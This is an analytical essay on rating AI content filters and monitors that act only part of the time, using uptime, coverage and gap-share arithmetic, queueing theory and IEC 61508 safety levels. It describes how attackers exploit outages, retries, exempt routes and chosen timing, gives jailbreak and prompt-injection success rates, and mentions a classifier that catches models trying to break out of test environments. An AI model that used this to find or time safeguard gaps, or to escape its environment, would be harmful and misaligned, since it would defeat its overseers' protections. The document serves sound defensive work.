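# How to judge the adequacy of intermittent safeguards such as content filters and monitors

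## Filters, monitors and the gaps they leave

Companies that sell access to AI models use safeguards to block or detect harmful use of a model, or harmful behaviour by the model itself. Many of these safeguards are intermittent, meaning they act only part of the time or on only part of the traffic. For example, a filter may crash for an hour, or a monitor may read one conversation in twenty. Engineers have long had ways to rate protection with the same weakness, such as smoke detectors and backup pumps. AI safeguards are harder to judge because some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, could come from very few conversations among a very large number. Judging such a safeguard therefore means asking how much protection it gives against those few conversations.

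### What a filter does to one request

A filter, or blocking classifier, is a program that checks requests and answers as they pass and stops those it classifies as harmful. It is often a language model smaller than the one it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

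Such a filter checks each exchange twice. It first reads the prompt alone. If the prompt passes, the model begins its answer, and the filter scores the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches as they appear, each time together with the preceding conversation. An earlier version used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and the second could pass an answer that looked innocent without its question. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, that version halted the answer as soon as the score crossed a threshold. Because the text appears on the screen as the model writes it, a user may have seen the opening lines by then.

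Reading all traffic closely takes a lot of computing, so developers build filters in stages. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that needed little computing screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a stronger classifier, which made the decision. Their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its filter reads all traffic even though its strongest classifier reads only a small part.

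*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sorts filters into those that judge the prompt before the model starts to answer, those that decide during the answer, and those that wait until it is complete. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists blocking or changing the answer, ending the session, and passing the case to a human reviewer as possible responses when a filter is triggered. On Claude Fable 5, a user whose biology question triggers the filter gets a reply from a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

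When the model works as an agent, running commands or opening web pages, the safeguard has to stop actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to break out of the company's own test environments. It blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What an offline monitor can still prevent

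An offline monitor is a program that reads records of activity afterwards and reports what looks harmful, so it cannot stop the acts it reports. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company's offline monitors outperform its real-time filters because nobody is waiting for their results and they can use more computing power. Offline monitors can also work from a longer record, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that stored logs reveal patterns that real-time detection misses. However, privacy rules and deletion schedules limit which records are available.

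A monitor can prevent only the acts that follow the one it reports. After a report, the company can close the account or retrain the filter against the trick that beat it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the time for a simple adjustment of this kind at one to ten days. Whether that is soon enough depends on the harm. Someone who needs a model's help for two months can lose access in the first week. But if one answer was enough for their purpose, the monitor provides little more than a record for investigators.

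Timing separates a filter from a monitor, so the same program can be either. OpenAI has a classifier that reasons about difficult cases, and *Exstill* reports that the company sometimes runs it alongside the answer to avoid delay. The verdict may then arrive after the user has read the answer, in which case the classifier is a monitor. The word "offline" also needs care, because *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, applies it to classifiers that help developers choose training data before release, which is a different job from filtering or monitoring answers.

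Filters and monitors sit on top of a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as layers of refusals, classifiers and offline detection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that developers use layers because every known technique has flaws, and when one layer fails another may still hold. A model whose filter is off still has its trained refusals, but it lacks the layer that developers added to stop determined people. Anthropic wrote that anyone could find published methods for getting round the refusals of most models that had no such filter.

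### Four ways to leave a gap

A gap is any time, route or share of traffic in which the safeguard does not act. The four cases below are invented, though each has real counterparts.

An outage leaves a gap in time when the safeguard is not working. Suppose a software update crashes a filter at two in the morning and an engineer restarts it at five. If the service keeps answering questions during those three hours, dangerous content can pass unfiltered. Returning errors until the filter is back would annoy users but let nothing dangerous through. Engineers say that a system fails open if it lets activity continue without its safeguard, and fails closed if it stops the activity.

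A filter has a gap in scope when it doesn't cover every route into the system. A company might connect its filter to its website and phone app, then add a third route for a business partner without connecting the filter to it. The filter still works on the first two routes, so nothing triggers an alarm, and the gap can last until somebody checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a real case that lasted eleven months.

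Sampling leaves a gap by design. To save money, a company might have its monitor read five in every hundred conversations, picked at random. That is enough to estimate how common some kind of misuse is, but it is poor protection against one particular conversation, which will probably go unread. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model says that monitoring all of the model's tool use for outside customers came at significant computing cost. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had mostly reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from its model evaluations, and only after the evaluations had been run.

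Some gaps are deliberate exemptions. A vaccine laboratory cannot work with a model that refuses to discuss viruses, so the developer checks the laboratory's credentials and turns the filter off for its account. A thief who copied the laboratory's access key could then use the model without the filter. Such exemptions are ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents one model under two names with different levels of safeguards, and only customers in trusted access programs can use the version adapted to cybersecurity and the life sciences. Testers also need exemptions, because a filter would hide the abilities they want to measure. The developer knows about these gaps, so it can add other safeguards to cover them. Anthropic described manual vetting, security requirements and continued monitoring for its exempt customers.

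### Gaps and misses

A working filter also lets some harmful requests through because it misclassifies them as harmless. These misses differ from the four gaps, in which the filter does not classify the request at all.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that a safeguard catches when it is working. The Frontier Model Forum calls this recall and points out that increasing it also increases false alarms. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, accepting many false alarms, and later narrowed the filter so that about 85% fewer requests fell back to the weaker model.

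Tests can measure a filter's sensitivity. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran its new filter on attacks that had worked for outside testers against an early version. The new filter blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. But the filter is always on during a test like this, so the result doesn't measure how often it is off in actual use.

Misses and gaps also differ in how much work an attacker must do. In a public contest that Anthropic held on an earlier filter, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past it on all eight, and Anthropic estimated that each of them needed at least 33 hours. To exploit a gap, an attacker doesn't have to defeat the filter, only to use the model while the filter is down. A footnote in the same report discusses periods when the answer filter is down and the model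 still answers harmful questions. Anthropic would regard such a period as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" one in which a universal jailbreak is available, meaning a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across a whole subject. It expected such periods to be rare.

### Uptime, coverage and gap share

Uptime is the share of time in which the safeguard is working. Coverage is the share of traffic, or of some other stated total, that the safeguard examines. The total has to be stated because a safeguard can have full coverage of one total and much less of another. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring of Astra, for example, takes in all tool-using activity in the model's external deployment. A conversation in which the model uses no tools lies outside that total. (Developers do not all use the word this way. In Anthropic's 2025 report "coverage" refers to how many questions in a set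 of harmful or hazardous ones the filter blocked, which is closer to sensitivity.)

Measuring danger requires counting exposures, which neither figure does. An exposure is a single occasion on which harm could follow if the safeguard is absent. Safety engineers call this a demand, as when a fire makes a demand on a sprinkler. Nearly all traffic, such as a request for a soup recipe, involves no exposure.

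The gap share is the share of dangerous exposures that fall in a gap. It can differ greatly from the share of time or traffic in the gap. If four of a year's ten dangerous requests arrive during one outage, the gap share is 40%, even with 99% uptime. The gap share can be higher than the share of time or traffic because word spreads that a filter is down, or because the accounts exempt from a biology filter belong to people who ask about biology. It can be lower if the gap is on a route that only a few careful employees use. Because dangerous exposures are harder to count than uptime, a developer may have a precise figure for uptime but only a guess at the gap share.

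### Harm that adds up and harm that comes at once

Suppose a filter removes insults from a chat service for schools. Each insult that gets through hurts somebody a little, so the harm over a year is roughly the number that get through multiplied by the harm each one does. It hardly matters whether they are spread evenly over the year or all come in March. When harm accumulates this way, a parent can learn most of what they would want to know from an average such as 99% uptime.

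Suppose the filter guards against help with a weapon that could kill thousands. If one person gets that help and uses it, the requests the filter stopped on other days do not offset the harm. The outcome depends on whether the requests that led to the event came during a gap. That in turn depends on how long each gap lasted, who was using the system, and whether they could tell the filter was off, none of which a yearly average shows. The average does give a fair estimate of the chance that one dangerous request, arriving at a random moment, meets no filter. It is a poor guide when requests come in series or when people can choose their moment.

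Some threats may involve a sudden attack that takes prolonged help to prepare. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that most of the risk lies in long processes that require dozens of answers over weeks or months. It did not design its protections to stop single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Because the help would have to continue for so long, Anthropic judged its safeguards sufficient even though it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in five to ten, or less.

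That is an average over time, and how reassuring it is depends on how the failures are spread. If the safeguards fail only on single days, far apart, a project that needs months of help would keep being interrupted, but three weeks of failure in a row might advance it a long way. The company conceded that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. It was also unsure how likely it was that someone could get a full plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out alone.

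Two hypothetical filters guard identical services, and each works 99% of the time over a year. One cuts out for a second or so at a time, adding up to about 36 seconds in every hour. The other runs without a fault until an update breaks it, and then stays off for three and a half days.

For the school chat service, the two filters are about equally good. Someone who wants forty connected answers about a weapon would benefit more from the longer outage, because the flickering filter might miss one answer and block the next. But if one short answer is enough, a person who repeats the same question all day has some chance in any week of the year of asking it during a second when the flickering filter is off, while the other filter gives that person only one opening.

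A safeguard meets a time-averaged standard if its average over a stated period is good enough, so the two filters rate equally under it. A per-exposure standard applies to each occasion whatever the average, and both filters breach it, one for seconds and the other for days. The problem is to decide which kind of standard suits which harm, and how much protection a figure like 99% represents.

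## How much protection a part-time safeguard gives

If a filter works 99% of the time, about one dangerous request in a hundred should arrive during an outage, at least if the timing of requests is unrelated to the outages. The protection weakens as the number of dangerous requests grows, because it becomes more likely that at least one will go unfiltered.

### The share that gets through

A safeguard stops a harmful request only if it examines the request and then classifies it correctly. Let c be the share of harmful exposures that the safeguard covers, and s its sensitivity. It stops a share c × s of them, so the share that gets through is

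1 − cs.

If a filter has 99% coverage and 99.9% sensitivity, about 1.1% of harmful requests get through. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 1,000 never reach the filter, and the filter misses 99 of the remaining 99,000. Gaps in coverage therefore let through about ten times as many harmful requests as classification errors do. Even a perfect classifier would not stop the 1,000 that never reach it, so improving the classifier can remove at most 9% of the failures.

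The balance is different for a weaker filter, such as the one Anthropic tested before releasing Claude Opus 4, which blocked 98.3% of a set of known attacks. At 99% coverage, a filter of that sensitivity would let 2.7% of attacks through, with 1 percentage point from the gap in coverage and 1.7 from misses, so work on either would help. In general, if c is coverage and s is sensitivity, the share that gets through is (1 − c) from the gap plus c(1 − s) from misses. A developer can compare the two to decide which problem to work on.

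In this formula, c must be the share of harmful exposures that the safeguard covers. Developers usually know only the share of time or traffic it covers, and using that figure instead assumes that harmful requests are no more common where the safeguard is absent than elsewhere. That assumption is safe for a monitor that reads a random 5% of conversations. Its c is 0.05, so at least 95% of harmful conversations go unread however good the classifier is, though the risk of being read may deter some people from trying.

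Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. If two layers fail independently and each lets through 1.1% of harmful requests, together they let through 1.1% of 1.1%, or about one in 8,000. Anthropic claims this kind of independence for some of its agents in the Claude Opus 5 system card, its July 2026 report on the model's safety tests. One safeguard inspects the data coming in and another inspects the actions going out, and the company argues that an attack must defeat each of them independently. That is plausible for misses, because the two safeguards inspect different material, but less so for gaps, because one faulty update or overlooked route can remove both layers at once.

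### The chance of at least one unprotected event

Suppose that N dangerous requests arrive in a year, sent by unrelated people at unrelated moments, and that the filter has uptime u. Each request finds the filter working with probability u. The probability that all of them do is u multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one meets a gap is one minus that. When gaps are a small part of the year, the result is very close to

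1 − exp(−N(1 − u)),

where exp is the exponential function and N(1 − u) is the expected number of requests that meet a gap. With 100 dangerous requests and 99% uptime, the expected number is one and the chance of at least one is 63%. Raising uptime to 99.9% reduces the expected number to a tenth and the chance to 9.5%.

| Dangerous requests a year | 99% uptime | 99.9% uptime | 99.99% uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
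| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the chance depends only on N multiplied by the share of time the filter is down. Ten times as many dangerous requests therefore cancel the benefit of one more nine of uptime. To keep the chance at 1%, the filter can be off for about 53 minutes a year if there are 100 dangerous requests a year, or about five minutes if there are 1,000.

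A developer can only guess at N, perhaps from the requests the filter blocked. Misjudging N by a factor of ten matters as much as the difference between 99% and 99.9% uptime.

The calculation so far ignores dangerous requests that the filter checks but fails to catch. Replacing 1 − u with 1 − cs, where c is coverage and s is sensitivity, accounts for them. For the filter with 99% coverage and 99.9% sensitivity, the chance that at least one of 100 dangerous requests gets through rises from 63% to 67%.

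The chance of a disaster is lower than the chance that a dangerous request goes unfiltered, because the model is also trained to refuse such requests and most people who got an answer would fail to do much with it. If one unfiltered dangerous request in a thousand led to a catastrophe, then with 100 dangerous requests a year and a filter with 99% uptime, the yearly risk would be about 0.1%. That might be tolerable if the catastrophe would cost a company money, but not if it would kill a city's population.

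### When the share of time down equals the gap share

The table is based on the assumption that a filter that is off 1% of the time is off for 1% of the dangerous requests. In *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, Wolff (1982) proved conditions under which this assumption is valid. He was working in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in which "customers" arrive at a "system" and find it in some state, such as busy or idle. Here the customers are dangerous requests, the system is the filter, and the state of interest is "off".

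A Poisson process is a stream of arrivals with a steady average rate, in which the number of arrivals in one stretch of time is independent of the number in any other. Phone calls from many unrelated households come close to it. Wolff showed that when arrivals are Poisson, the fraction that find a system in a given state equals, in the long run, the fraction of time the system spends in that state. This holds if, at every moment, future arrivals are independent of the system's states up to then, a condition Wolff called lack of anticipation.

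The proof divides the year into very short slices. Under the condition, a dangerous request is equally likely to arrive in a slice whether the filter is on or off when the slice begins. Adding up the chances for the slices in which the filter is off gives the expected number of requests that meet a gap. For a period of any length, this equals the arrival rate multiplied by the expected time off. Wolff then showed that over a long period the difference between the actual count and this product becomes negligible relative to the time elapsed, so the fraction of requests that meet a gap must match the fraction of time the filter is off.

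They need not agree in any one year, when luck decides how many of a handful of dangerous requests fall in a gap.

The condition rules out any link from the filter's past or present state to later arrivals, but it allows requests to affect the filter. A flood of requests could even crash it, and the theorem would still hold as long as the crash did not change which requests came next.

The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) has an example in which the condition fails harmlessly. If a server always finishes with one customer before the next arrives, every arriving customer finds an empty queue, although the queue is not empty all the time. Similarly, if a service closes to users while engineers restart its filter, no request reaches the service while the filter is down.

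Wolff also allowed the arrival rate to change with time. The share of arrivals that find the filter off is then the share of time it is off, with each minute weighted by the arrival rate. If dangerous requests come three times as often during eight daytime hours as during the other sixteen, and engineers take the filter down for 1% of the time, then 1.8% of dangerous requests meet no filter if the engineers always work by day, and 0.6% if they always work at night. Uptime is 99% in both cases, so an ordinary uptime figure doesn't show the difference. In *Meaningful Availability*, a paper on Google's office software, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) criticise time-based measures for giving a night-time outage the same weight as one at peak hours.

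The share of dangerous requests that arrive while a filter is on can equal the share of time it is on even if arrivals are not Poisson. Melamed and Whitt (1990), in *On Arrivals That See Time Averages*, found that the exact requirement for a statistically steady system is that the arrival rate, given the system's present state, does not depend on that state. For a filter, this means that dangerous requests are equally frequent per minute whether it is on or off. Some non-Poisson streams meet this requirement, but Wolff (1990), in *A Note on PASTA and Anti-PASTA for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, observed that the average seen by arrivals usually differs from the time average when arrivals are not Poisson.

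A filter's uptime can overstate the share of requests it checks, often because requests arrive in bursts. Peköz, Ross and Seshadri (2008), in *How Nearly Do Arriving Customers See Time-Average Behavior?*, point out that when customers come in rare, heavy bursts, most of them can find a long queue at a place that is usually empty. Similarly, a filter that lets requests through unchecked when overloaded would miss most of the requests from an automated campaign large enough to overload it, even if its uptime for the year was excellent.

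Peköz and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the share of arrivals that find a system in a given state can differ from the share of time it spends in that state, using only the pattern of intervals between arrivals. In their numerical examples, where arrivals are more regular than in a Poisson process, the limit was between 18 and 34 percentage points and the true difference was between 7 and 20. If a filter is off 1% of the time, even an 18-point limit would allow up to 19% of requests to arrive while it is off. The spacing of requests is therefore not enough to tell whether the true figure is 1% or 10%.

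### When dangerous requests concentrate in the gap

The simplest departure from Wolff's condition is a gap that attracts danger. Let g be the share of traffic without a filter, and suppose that dangerous requests are r times as common there as in the rest of the traffic. Out of 10,000 requests, with g at 1%, 100 are uncovered and 9,900 covered. If r is 20, the 100 uncovered requests contain as many dangerous ones as 2,000 covered requests would. The gap share is therefore 2,000 divided by 11,900, or 17%. In symbols it is

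gr / (gr + 1 − g).

Melamed and Whitt's condition describes the case where r is 1, in which the formula reduces to g. With g still at 1%, the gap share is 0.1% if r is 0.1, 4.8% if r is 5, and about 50% if r is 100.

Putting the gap share into the first formula shows how good figures can mislead. A company could correctly report 99% coverage of traffic and 99.9% sensitivity. But with r at 20, the safeguard would cover only 83% of dangerous requests, and 17% would get through instead of the 1.1% those figures suggest. If the company received 100 dangerous requests a year, it should expect about 17 to reach the model unfiltered. To bring the gap share back to 1%, it would have to cut uncovered traffic to 0.05%.

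For customers whom a developer has exempted from a biology filter, r depends on what "dangerous" means. If it means that the answer would be dangerous in the wrong hands, r is probably high. If it means that the person asking intends harm, r may be well below one, because the developer has checked who these customers are. Vetting was also the main protection on the contractor route that had no filter for eleven months. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to that route. If outsiders learn that a route is unfiltered and can get access to it, r can rise while g stays the same.

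Measuring r is hard because the safeguard that would count dangerous requests isn't running on the uncovered traffic. Unless the company kept records of that traffic and examines them later, it has to guess how many dangerous requests the traffic contained.

### Scattered gaps and long gaps

Some harms require several unfiltered answers. Suppose a task needs five, and a person can send each request only once. If each request has an independent 1% chance of hitting a gap in the safeguard, the chance that all five get through is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If a million people tried, probably all of them would fail.

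That result depends entirely on the requests encountering downtime independently of one another. The same 1% of downtime could instead come in a single outage of 87.6 hours, with the person sending all five requests within one hour at a random time of year. If the first request falls in the outage, the other four almost certainly do too. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then just under 1%, about a hundred million times higher than in the independent case, although the filter's uptime is still 99%.

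The length of the task matters as much as the length of the gap. If a task's requests are spread over T hours and the safeguard has one gap of L hours in a year, the chance that all the requests fall inside the gap is roughly (L − T) divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. If T is longer than L, the chance is zero. This calculation underlies Anthropic's view that isolated days of failure are tolerable when a weapon project needs weeks or months of help.

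However, a project that takes two weeks may not require two weeks of access to the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a misuse attempt as one on which a novice spends more than two weeks, but part of that time would go on buying materials or on practical work. A person who saved up their questions could ask them all in an evening, so a gap of a few hours in the safeguard would be long enough. A short gap would be insufficient only if later questions depended on results that take time to obtain.

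The average length of a safeguard's gaps is a poor guide to the length of the gaps in which dangerous requests arrive. Consider a year with 100 gaps of one minute and one gap of ten hours. The average gap lasts about seven minutes. But the ten-hour gap accounts for 600 of the 700 minutes, so a request that arrives at a random moment and falls in a gap has an 86% chance of falling in that one. The gap around such a request lasts more than eight hours on average. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that, in general, a person who turns up at an arbitrary time is more likely to land in a long interval than in a short one. Silent failures tend to produce the long gaps, because nobody starts a repair until a test or an accident reveals them.

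Concentrating a filter's downtime has one advantage when a single answer is enough to cause harm. Suppose a filter runs perfectly for nine years and is off for 36.5 days in the tenth, which gives it 99% uptime over the decade. If unrelated people make 100 dangerous requests a year, about ten get through in the tenth year and none in the other nine. The chance of at least one getting through in a year picked at random is 10%, compared with 63% for a filter that is off for 1% of every year, although the expected number over the decade is ten for both. Concentrated downtime therefore leaves fewer years at risk of a catastrophe from a single answer, but it also gives anyone who needs a series of answers a month in which to get them.

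This is enough to finish comparing the two filters from the background section, one that repeatedly goes off for about a second and one with a single outage of three and a half days.

| What the filter faces | Flickering filter | Filter with one long outage |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a random moment | 1% | 1% |
| 100 unrelated people, one request each | 63% | 63% |
| One person making 100 tries within a day | 63% | about 1.3% |
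| Five requests within an hour, all needed, each sent once | one in ten billion | about 1% |
| Five requests spread evenly over two weeks, all needed, each sent once | one in ten billion | zero |

Each entry is the chance that at least one person succeeds. In the first two rows, it doesn't matter how the downtime is spread over the year, because unrelated people each have the same 1% chance whenever it occurs. The timing of the downtime does matter when requests are related.

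The table slightly understates the protection a flickering filter can give, because it assumes the filter makes its decision in an instant. A filter that scores the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far, could come back on after a second and still stop most of the answer. A filter that reads only the prompt can't recover this way, because it doesn't check the answer.

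### Retries

A person whose request is blocked can send it again. If a filter worked 99% of the time and each try had an independent 1% chance of arriving while it was off, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That is the same as the chance that at least one of 100 people would get through if each tried once.

Hauer and colleagues compare a service that fails for ten seconds at the top of every hour with one that fails for six hours at a busy time once a quarter. Both are down for about 0.3% of the time. They regard the hourly failures as a minor nuisance, because users can try again, and the six-hour failure as a major outage. That ranking suits email or shared documents, but for a filter that guards against harm from a single answer, the hourly failures are worse, because retrying helps the attacker.

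Real retries are rarely independent. With the long outage, 100 tries in one day are little more likely to succeed than one, because the filter is almost certainly either on or off for all of them. *Analysis of Triggered Packet Streams* (2026) studies a similar pattern in data networks, where each customer triggers another after a random delay. Wolff's theorem does not directly apply to the triggered customers, even though they form a Poisson process when viewed alone, because each one follows an earlier customer that has already affected the queue.

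A retry follows a block, so the filter was working a moment ago. If the filter goes off for long stretches at a time, a quick retry is therefore less likely than a fresh request to arrive while the filter is off.

Misses are also not independent in published tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. In a benchmark that Anthropic reports in its system card, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. Independent attempts would have given 3.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, where independence would have given 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for an earlier model of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts would have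 given 99% within a hundred.

Retrying helped the attacker a great deal in each case, though less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are hardly vulnerable at all and further attempts on them achieve nothing. Results from another test in the same system card fit this explanation. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acted, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All the successes were on one task, where the success rate was about 7.5%, so the average doesn't describe any of the tasks well.

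People make fewer attempts when a failed one has consequences. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter and a company closes an account after five blocked requests, a person has a 4.9% chance of getting through before losing the account. With twenty accounts, the chance rises to 63%. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which uptime does not measure. Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Each attempt the filter blocks can leave a record.

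Scattered gaps also protect much less against long tasks when retrying is easy. The one-in-ten-billion figure applies only if each of the five requests gets one try. If the person can try each request 100 times and keep the answers obtained so far, the chance of getting any given answer is 63%, and the chance of getting all five is 0.63⁵, or about 10%.

Clymer and colleagues propose a measure that includes the effort of retrying after a ban. In their hypothetical evaluation, a team of hired attackers tries to get a model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled for each attacker against the time spent. The system tells attackers when they would have been banned but lets them keep their accounts. For each simulated ban, the developer adds the effort of getting a new account, as estimated by a separate team, to the attacker's time. The developer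 then compares the total effort with the time that a novice would be willing to spend. If retrying takes little effort, the curve is steep even when a high share of requests is blocked.

### Chosen timing

Someone who retries is searching blindly for a gap. Someone who can tell when the filter is off doesn't need to search, so the share of time it is down hardly matters to them. Even 99.999% uptime leaves about five minutes a year without a filter. In the gap-share formula, being able to tell when the filter is off corresponds to letting r grow without limit, and the gap share then approaches 100% however small g is.

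In that case, protection depends on whether a gap lasts long enough to be useful and whether the developer closes it before anyone exploits it. The flickering filter protects better, because knowing that it is off is little use if it will be on again in a second. The filter with the long outage is off for three and a half days, which is long enough for the news to spread and for people to act on it.

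Clymer and colleagues' safety argument requires the developer to bound the risk that would arise over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly became ineffective. The month stands for the time the developer needs to notice the change and correct it, and they say its length is arbitrary. The test doesn't average protection over time, so a developer whose filter is off for one day in a hundred and a developer whose filter has never failed both have to show that a month without protection would be tolerable, or that they would react faster. The argument also claims, separately, that the safeguards will stay in place for the whole deployment. An outage contradicts that claim, and tests of a working filter cannot support it.

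### What an average can still establish

The expected number of dangerous requests that go unfiltered is the total number multiplied by the gap share. This is true however the requests and gaps are arranged, because expected numbers add up even when the events depend on each other. If people send 50,000 insults a year on the school chat service, and insults are no more common during filter outages, 99% uptime means that about 500 go unfiltered. An average is enough for harms that add up in this way, provided that people do not learn to save their insults for the outages.

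The expected number of unprotected events is also useful for rare and severe harms, because the chance of at least one such event can never exceed it. With ten dangerous requests a year and a gap share of 0.01%, that chance is at most 0.1% a year. A limit also applies to tasks that need a series of answers. A five-request task succeeds only if all five requests fall in gaps, so its chance of success is at most the chance that the first one does, which is 1% at a gap share of 1%. The chance of success is very close to that limit with the long outage and far below it with the scattered gaps.

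A good enough average can therefore show that a safeguard is adequate even against a catastrophe, if the ceiling is already tolerable, but the average has to be very good. If a developer expects 100 serious projects a year and will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that any of them begins in a gap, the gap share must be no more than 0.001%. That allows about five minutes of downtime a year if dangerous requests are no more common in the gap than elsewhere. Retries count as further requests, so they reduce the allowed downtime. The ceiling doesn't depend on uptime for people who can choose when to send their requests, because they control the gap share.

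## How safety engineers rate protection that is sometimes unavailable

Chemical plants and railways also depend on safeguards that are sometimes unavailable. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 sets out how to rate safeguards built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve that together relieve a tank when the pressure gets too high. A companion standard, IEC 61511, applies the same principles in oil, gas, chemicals and other process industries. IEC 61508 has one measure for safeguards that rarely have to act and another for those that often do. A content filter has something in common with both kinds.

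### Two measures and four levels

IEC 61508 puts a safety function in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if it has to act more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps things safe as part of normal operation. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, give railway signalling as an example of continuous mode, while emergency systems in the process industry are usually low-demand.

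For low-demand functions, the standard uses the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the chance that the function cannot act if a demand comes at a random moment. For the other two modes, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH, from an older name that began with "probability"). A failure is dangerous if it stops the function from protecting anything, so a valve that opens unnecessarily is only a nuisance.

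Each measure has four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

| Level | PFDavg (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A function at SIL 1 may fail on up to one demand in ten, or have up to one dangerous failure in about eleven years of operation. A function that performs worse than this does not count as a safety function. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the standard also accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, writes that the committee's reasons for these limits are not public. She suggests that better figures would be hard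 to support with evidence when demands are rare, and that each level spans a factor of ten because the data may be uncertain by about that much.

The two columns match at one demand a year. A year is roughly 10,000 hours, so 10⁻⁵ failures an hour is about one failure in ten years. A function that gets one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten also leads to one accident in ten years. *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, points out this match.

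*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, also defines PFDavg as the mean share of time in which the function is down, so it equals one minus uptime, as long as unnoticed failures count as downtime. A filter with 99% uptime has a PFDavg of 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But these are low-demand bands, meant for functions that have to act at most once a year, so the rating is of little use for judging a filter that faces 100 dangerous requests a year.

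### Silent failures and the time between tests

A shutdown valve may sit idle for years, and it can jam without anyone noticing. IEC 61508 calls this kind of silent failure "dangerous undetected". It lasts until the next demand or the next proof test, in which engineers deliberately make the function act. Faults that the equipment reports automatically matter much less, because repairs begin at once. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a sensor has three reported faults for every silent one, and repairs take eight hours. With yearly tests, the silent failures alone give an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 0.00438. Including the reported faults and repairs raises it only to 0.00441.

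Let λ be the rate of silent failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. Suppose that each test finds any silent failure and that the repair makes the equipment as good as new. At a time t after a test, the chance that the equipment has failed is 1 − exp(−λt). As long as λτ is below about 0.1, this is very close to λt, so the chance rises in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. The average height of such a line is half its peak:

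PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2.

Counting downtime gives the same result. The probability of a failure between two tests is λτ. The failure is about equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average half the interval remains when it occurs.

Suppose a safeguard fails silently at a rate of 0.00001 an hour, or about once in eleven years. With yearly tests, its PFDavg is 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.044, which falls within SIL 1. Testing the same equipment monthly lowers its PFDavg to 0.0037, which falls within SIL 2.

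The chance that the equipment has failed rises between tests. With yearly tests, it is close to zero the day after a test and about 0.088, twice the average, the day before the next one. A graph of this chance over several years has a sawtooth shape. The downtime is also spread unevenly between years. An average of 0.044 amounts to 16 days a year, but the equipment works without interruption in about eleven years out of twelve and is down for roughly half of the remaining one.

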